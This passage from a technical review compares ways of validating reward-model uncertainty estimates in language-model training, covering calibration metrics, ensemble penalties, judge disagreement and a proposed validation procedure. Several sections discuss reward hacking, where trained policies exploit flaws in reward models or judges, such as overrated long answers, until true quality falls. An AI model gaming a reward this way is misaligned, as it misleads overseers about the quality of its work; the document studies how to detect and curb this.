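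Calibration and decision quality agree less among the better penalties. In the remaining three tasks, the best penalty was the largest predicted noise, which tracked the error less closely than the ensemble measures did. The largest difference between any two ensemble members had nearly the same correlations as the standard deviation, but the algorithm never chose it. Although the variance and the standard deviation ranked errors almost identically, the variance gave significant gains on the running robot but never did well on the one-legged robot. Lu and colleagues conclude that the shape of a penalty's distribution may be as important as its calibration.

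The tuned policies averaged 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO, an earlier method that penalizes the largest predicted noise. Better uncertainty estimates may not explain most of this gain, because the algorithm also tuned other settings and often picked much longer simulated runs. A more controlled comparison fixed the penalty as the standard deviation, used longer runs and set the coefficient by one automatic rule for all tasks. It averaged 49.0, but it still differed from MOPO in more than the penalty.

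Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties detect the 10% of simulated steps with the largest errors and, separately, the 10% farthest from the training data. With the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty, the area under the curve was 0.90 for large errors and 0.79 for distance (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection). A good penalty was thus low on some unfamiliar steps because the simulator predicted them well. The same distinction between error and distance applies to reward models. A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the starting policy, and the spread of a Bayesian last layer grows with distance from the training pairs in embedding space, whether or not the reward is wrong there. Correlation with actual error is the better criterion, but measuring it requires a gold reward.

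### POETS and the limit on correlation

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, measured both calibration and decisions with language models. They train an ensemble of policies instead of an ensemble of reward models. This is possible because the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so any policy π implies a reward:

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

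The constant is the same for every response to a prompt. The 16 policies share most of their parameters and differ in a small addition to the final layer. Each policy is trained with its own random weight on each training response (0, 1, 2 and so on), which makes their implied rewards differ most where data are scarce. To generate each new response, the system picks one of the 16 policies at random, an approximate form of Thompson sampling.

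Menet and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on three tasks in which a 47-million-parameter model designs molecules and a program scores them. They correlated the variance of the implied rewards with the squared error of their mean, after subtracting a group average to remove the constant offset. The correlations were 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47, close to the highest a perfect model could reach.

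Let V be the stated variance and E the error. If the model is perfectly calibrated with Gaussian errors, then E² = V · Z², where Z is a standard normal variable independent of V. Since Z² has a mean of 1 and Z⁴ a mean of 3,

Cov(V, E²) = E[V²] − E[V]² = Var(V)

Var(E²) = 3 · E[V²] − E[V]² = 3 · Var(V) + 2 · E[V]²

(with E[·] for an average). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

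correlation = 1 / √(3 + 2 · E[V]²/Var(V)) ≤ 1/√3 ≈ 0.577

The correlation approaches 0.577 only if the variances differ enormously between responses. A perfect model gets 0.45 if the standard deviation of the variances equals their mean, and 0.30 if it is half their mean. Gleave and Irving's rank correlations also have an upper limit, but at a different value, so the two cannot be compared directly.

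Menet and colleagues call their ensemble near-optimally calibrated, but the correlation of 0.47 cannot establish this, because multiplying every variance by 100 would make the intervals ten times as wide without changing the correlation. The correlation does support the claim that the variance identifies the larger errors about as well as one could hope for.

POETS also made good decisions, finding high-scoring proteins, molecules and quantum circuits in fewer trials than GRPO, which trains a single policy. In a programming experiment, both methods trained on an average of 2.65 public tests per problem, and Menet and colleagues then ran about 37 private tests, which are equivalent to the gold reward. When they let GRPO's final layer learn as fast as the ensemble's, GRPO overfitted to the public tests, while the gains of POETS carried over to the private ones. But they did not measure calibration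 in that experiment or compare ensembles with better and worse calibration on the same task, so although good uncertainty estimates and good decisions occurred together, the results don't show that one caused the other.

### Reward-model accuracy and policy regret

The closest equivalent for ordinary reward models measures accuracy instead of uncertainty. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on held-out comparisons from RewardBench. They also optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, then compared the two policies' gains in gold reward.

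Proxies with higher accuracy lost less of the possible gain. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. But proxies of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The correlations may also overstate how well accuracy predicts policy performance, because flipping labels creates larger differences between reward models than a developer choosing among serious candidates would usually see. The 90 combinations also reuse the same ten models, so they are far from independent observations.

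A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher. Doubling all the rewards leaves accuracy unchanged but makes every predicted probability more extreme, which can change the model's calibration. Best-of-n sampling also returns the same response after the doubling. Calibration could therefore vary widely between reward models without affecting the policy that best-of-n sampling produces, while accuracy at least concerns the ranking that best-of-n sampling uses.

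The choice of test comparisons changed how well accuracy predicted the outcome. Accuracy was most predictive for reinforcement learning when the comparisons were between a top-ranked response and a middling one, and for best-of-n when they were between a middling response and a poor one. This is probably because reinforcement learning optimizes the policy further, until only distinctions among good responses still matter. Drawing the test responses from the language model about to be optimized did not consistently make accuracy more predictive, but collecting more responses per prompt did, even with the same total number of labels.

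## Which test should guide which use

Training policies to compare uncertainty estimates takes far more compute than scoring a fixed set of labeled comparisons, so developers have to decide how useful each kind of test is. The evidence only partly supports the assumptions behind the arguments for both.

### The case for downstream tests

Developers use uncertainty estimates to make decisions, so a test should measure whether those decisions improve. Nobody observes true rewards, so developers can rarely check how often an interval contains them. A trained policy also produces unusual responses that a held-out dataset lacks, so a test that includes policy training will cover failures that the dataset misses.

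*Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) made an early version of this argument for classifiers. It proposed five downstream tasks for comparing methods with very different outputs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, likewise explain that researchers rely on such tasks for lack of an observable baseline.

Most uses of uncertainty are decisions, but a decision's result depends on the whole pipeline. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) compared two judges that estimate the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Both are built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One is a product of their company, FuturixAI, and has an output layer trained to make decisions. The other uses the language model's probabilities for the answer options. They calibrated both judges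 on the same labels, trained a small policy with each, and checked all 25,600 training answers per run against an answer key that the judges never saw.

The company's judge had about half the calibration error of the other judge (0.074 against 0.141). Yet the policies trained with them scored 76.8% and 75.5% on a standard mathematics test, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.5 to 3.1 points. The policy scores alone were not enough to tell the judges apart. One reason is that GRPO learns from differences within a group of eight answers, and in 57% of the groups the answers were all right or all wrong. The experiment trained only one policy per judge, so the interval reflects variation between test problems but not between training runs.

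A training pipeline can also improve a policy when the reward is uninformative. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen models sometimes get better at mathematics when trained with random rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore trained a third policy with random rewards, and it gained an insignificant 0.65 points. Without this control, they could not have estimated how much of the 4.65-point gain with their judge came from the training procedure itself.

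Downstream comparisons are most informative when only the use of uncertainty changes. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) trained policies on scores that combine several grading criteria, and gave less weight to criteria on which the grader was unsure. Every method that used uncertainty beat equal weights. With one policy model, the best method won 48.7% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 42.4% for the runner-up. These results are good evidence that weighting criteria by uncertainty is useful.

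### Tuning and transfer

Downstream tests are also limited by unobserved true rewards, because a judge's scores have to substitute for true rewards when the policy is evaluated. Suppose the gold judge overrates long answers and a weak penalty lets answers grow. A developer who tunes the penalty on this judge's scores will choose a weak one, which will then appear to work when the same judge evaluates the policy.

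A second judge can expose this kind of error. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), three judges rated the same counseling conversations from two policies. One policy was trained on a reward model alone, and the other on the reward model plus penalties for behaviors that exploit it. All three judges rated the second policy higher at the end of training, but its lead was 0.43, 0.52 or 0.70 points depending on the judge, so the direction of the result was much more consistent across judges than its size.

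*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports its main results under two gold reward models, their average and a separate judge, and the results have the same direction under all four. The two gold models' scores correlated at 0.925 on reference outputs. Gold evaluators do not always agree this closely, since the two gold judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* were negatively correlated on open-ended prompts.

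The premise about unusual responses is the strongest of the three, but each experiment covers only the responses its own policy and search produced. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, gold reward rose and then fell during reinforcement learning but not in best-of-n sampling with up to 256 responses, so testing a penalty only with best-of-n there could not have shown whether it prevents overoptimization.

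Changing the policy can even change the true value that the reward model is supposed to predict. This happens with process rewards, which score a partial solution by the probability that a policy will complete it correctly. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) writes r for the score, q₁ for the success probability of the policy that produced the training data, and q₂ for that of the policy now in use:

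r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

If r and q₁ are both 0.7 and a weaker policy has a q₂ of 0.5, the score is exactly right for the old policy and 0.2 too high for the weaker one. Nothing in the old policy's results would make the members of an ensemble trained on them disagree about this score. The paper found this kind of upward bias with a weak policy, and the bias was larger on unfamiliar problems. For complete responses the last term is zero, because the quality of a finished response does not depend on which policy wrote it.

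### The case for intrinsic tests

*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training, arguing that reinforcement learning and DPO add confounding variables and that finding reliable uncertainty estimates in isolation gives researchers a better foundation than costly end-to-end experiments. Agnihotri and Kapoor's results support the point about confounding, because the direct comparison showed a difference between two judges that the trained policies did not show.

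The weaker premise is that an estimate that is good in isolation is good for every later use. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that its ranking score makes trade-offs that may not fully reflect how useful a model is downstream, and its appendix shows how models that behave differently can get equal scores. The next table illustrates this with the version of the score that *RewardUQ* uses (α = 0.2). Both models judge the same 110 comparisons and get 100 right. The last two rows assume that a developer sends every unconfident comparison to a stronger judge that makes no mistakes.

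| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 40 | 57 |
| Confident and wrong | 2 | 7 |
| Ranking score | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Comparisons sent to the judge | 68 | 46 |
| Errors that remain | 2 | 7 |

Model 1 is better if avoiding an error is worth more than 4.4 calls to the judge, and Model 2 is better otherwise. A single score can't determine which to use unless we also know how many calls avoiding an error is worth.

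An evaluator can run an intrinsic test on a trained policy's responses as well as on held-out pairs. This addresses the common objection that held-out pairs are not optimized responses, since that objection is about which responses are tested. The objection applies, for example, to Pan and colleagues, who do not recalibrate their intervals during policy training although the responses change.

Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their judge's estimates with the policy's true accuracy during training. They had calibrated the judge on answers from four other language models, and the calibration largely carried over, since the average estimate stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. In another run, which used only problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, with an average estimate of 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones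 well (an area under the curve of 0.89). A rule that uses only the ranking could therefore have worked on those problems, though the probabilities themselves were too high to use directly.

These measurements were possible because mathematics problems have answer keys. They concern the probability that an answer is correct, which is easier to check than an interval for a reward. The runs also lasted only 50 to 100 steps, so they provide little evidence about calibration under heavy optimization.

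Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration on particular kinds of questions. Of the answers to which the company's judge gave a probability above 0.9, 94% were correct on a general knowledge test but only 74% were correct on programming problems.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a similar gap between how well scores agree overall and how well they guide choices. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But picking its top-rated response achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. Most of the variance in both sets of scores (74% and 81%) was between prompts, and the correlation among responses to the same prompt was only 0.27. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributed only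 about 0.06 of the 0.47.

If a reward model is equally unsure about all responses to hard prompts and equally sure about all responses to easy ones, its uncertainty will correlate with its errors across the dataset. But subtracting that uncertainty from the rewards will not change which response to a prompt scores highest. An intrinsic test for an uncertainty penalty should therefore measure the correlation among responses to the same prompt.

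### Choosing the property by the use

Hofman and colleagues argue that no measure of uncertainty is best for every task. They define epistemic uncertainty as how much a model's expected loss would fall if it used the true probabilities, so each loss function gives a different measure. Log loss penalizes any error in the probabilities, while zero-one loss counts only whether the model picks the right winner. The table applies both losses to two reward heads that predict whether response A will beat response B.

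| Heads' probabilities for A | Uncertainty, log loss | Uncertainty, zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 99% | 0.14 | 0 |
| 40% and 65% | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The heads' predictions are further apart on the first pair, but both heads predict that A will win. On the second pair, they predict different winners. The two measures therefore rank the pairs in opposite orders, although they use the same heads. Hofman and colleagues found in experiments with classifiers that the log-loss measure was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while the zero-one measure was consistently best at choosing examples to label. When a model is allowed to decline to answer, the measure should ideally use the same loss as the task.

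*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports slightly more agreement across tasks. Methods that did well on one task tended to do well on most others, though the correlations were imperfect and detecting unfamiliar inputs was an exception. A developer can therefore use an intrinsic test to screen out poor methods before testing the intended use. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, follows the same approach and offers different metrics for different tasks.

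For reward models, the main uses need different properties:

| Use | Property needed | Test | Error that a pass could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned penalty | Larger spreads for overrated responses to the same prompt, up to a common factor | Real against shuffled penalty, both tuned, at the same n or KL distance | Intervals that are all too narrow |
| Fixed penalty | The same pattern, with the right scale on optimized responses | Gold reward at the preset coefficient, plus actual squared errors against stated variances | A wrong scale that happens to offset a poor choice of caution |
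| Stopping alarm | A rise before gold reward peaks, at a similar level in each run | Threshold set on some runs and compared with a KL threshold on new ones | A shared error that causes no rise in a later run |
| Query selection | Pairs ranked by how much a label would help | Equal label budgets, against random pairs and a rule without uncertainty | Spreads on the wrong scale |
| Routing to a stronger judge | Comparisons ranked by how much the judge would improve on the reward model | Accuracy at each share sent, against random choice within each type of task | A threshold that sends too many or too few new comparisons |
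| Stated guarantee | The promised coverage for the responses that the system selects | Failures counted on fresh labeled responses from the same selection process | Low coverage for one kind of prompt, or biased labels |

The fixed penalty needs the right scale because, as Hahami and colleagues point out, it has no tuned coefficient to absorb miscalibration.

Routing depends on how much the fallback would improve the result, as well as on where the reward model is likely to be wrong. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests a robot that can hand a task over to a more capable supervisor. If the robot succeeds with probability p and the supervisor with probability s, handing over raises the chance of success by s − p, which is zero when both are certain to fail. The paper compares each uncertainty estimate's gain over random referral with the gain from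 a perfect choice made in hindsight. Xu and colleagues also used random referral as a baseline for reward models, but didn't include the perfect choice as an upper limit.

The robot study's separate calibration test includes a deliberately trivial score based only on the number of training demonstrations for each task. An evaluator of reward models could do the same with the number of training pairs for each type of prompt. If an uncertainty estimate does no better than this count, the test gives no evidence that the estimate contains information about individual responses.

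### Separate tests for searching and accepting

A single system can use a rough estimate for one decision and a strict test for another. *RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves the written instructions that a language model follows when grading student answers. In each round, a generator proposes five edits, and five small models predict how many grading errors each edit would correct and how many it would introduce. The system lowers the predicted benefit and raises the predicted harm in proportion to the models' disagreement, then selects the most promising edit.

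Pu and colleagues state that these adjusted scores have no coverage guarantee. If the disagreement is miscalibrated, the system may waste a round on a poor edit, but it cannot adopt an edit based on the scores alone.

The system tests the edit on fresh answers graded by humans. For each boundary between neighboring scores, it counts the wrong decisions that the edit corrects and the right ones that it makes wrong. The system accepts the edit only if exact binomial bounds show that it corrects at least 80% of the errors it targets and makes no more than 8% of right decisions wrong at each boundary checked.

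This takes a fair amount of data. With three boundaries and a total error probability of 5%, the system needs four bounds, each with an error probability of 1.25%. Even if the edit turns no right decision wrong, each boundary needs at least 53 decisions that were right before the edit, because 0.92⁵³ is just below 0.0125. The target boundary also needs at least 20 that were wrong, all of which the edit must correct. A joint guarantee over five rounds would raise these minimums to 72 and 27.

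The bounds assume that the fresh answers are independent draws from the population of interest, that the human grades are correct, and that the system chooses the edit without seeing those answers. Each guarantee covers one edit, so a system that tries many bad edits will eventually accept one unless it divides the permitted error among them. The guarantee also does not extend to a different population of students.

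On one essay dataset, accepting edits based on predictions alone made 14.2% of previously correct decisions wrong. That figure was 7.8% with a rule based on observed rates and 3.2% with the stricter test based on bounds. Agreement with human graders, on a scale to 100, was 41.2 with predictions alone, 46.0 with observed rates and 45.1 with bounds. The stricter test therefore spoiled less than half as many correct decisions as the observed-rate rule, with agreement only 0.9 points lower.

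However, one reported figure is hard to reconcile with the acceptance rule. The selected edits corrected an average of 16.2% of the targeted errors, not the required 80%, so nearly all of them should have failed. Yet accuracy on this dataset rose from 18.2% to 46.7% within five rounds. Either a few exceptional edits explain both numbers, or the system did not apply the rule as described. The division of work is sound in principle, but these results are weak evidence of how well it performs.

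Developers could divide the work in the same way for reward models, using uncertainty to choose which trained policy to test and fresh human labels to decide whether to release it. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of responses fall below a promised standard, they would need at least 59 independent responses with no failures. To allow for ten attempts with different policies, they would need 104.

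### A proposed validation procedure

The following procedure for uncertainty penalties is a proposal drawn from this evidence, not an established protocol.

1. Before training, state the intended use and the smallest improvement that would matter. Set aside separate prompts for tuning, for putting scores on a common scale and for the final evaluation.
2. Choose the penalty coefficient, the KL coefficient and the stopping point with one gold judge. Tune the controls equally hard, including the plain ensemble mean and a shuffled penalty.
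3. Evaluate the final policies with a second gold judge that played no part in tuning. It should come from a different model family or, better, be a program that checks answers or a group of human raters. Report the results under each judge separately.
4. Measure coverage on responses from the optimized policy, and report it for each type of prompt as well as overall.
5. Repeat everything with new random seeds for both the reward model and the policy.
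6. Test the chosen settings, without retuning, on another policy or a more intensive search.

Coverage is the hardest of these to measure, because a reward has no natural zero or unit. An evaluator can avoid needing a zero by checking intervals for the difference in reward between an optimized response and an ordinary response to the same prompt. The evaluator still needs to rescale the second judge's scores to the reward model's units, and should use only ordinary responses to do so, because rescaling on optimized responses could hide the error the test is meant to find.

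Noise in the gold judge makes coverage look worse than it is. If the judge's error in the difference is independent of the reward model's error and equally large, a correct 95% interval will appear to cover only 83% of cases. Human labels on a subset of the responses would help distinguish a noisy judge from intervals that are too narrow. With 400 independent prompts, a measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious failure.

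The number of seeds matters because training runs vary. If final gold reward has a standard deviation of s across runs, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of 0.82s with three runs each and 0.45s with ten. The three-seed policy-training pilot in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* could neither establish a benefit nor rule out a meaningful one. Testing can start with best-of-n sampling, which takes less compute because the evaluator can score the same responses under every method. However, it cannot replace reinforcement learning if gold reward falls only during reinforcement learning.

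The results can support one use of the uncertainty estimates and rule out another. Suppose the real penalty beats the shuffled one under the second judge, but the 95% intervals cover only 70% of the differences for optimized responses. The developer can keep the penalty but should not present the intervals as margins of error. A gain that appears only under the judge used for tuning should not count until human raters have compared the policies.
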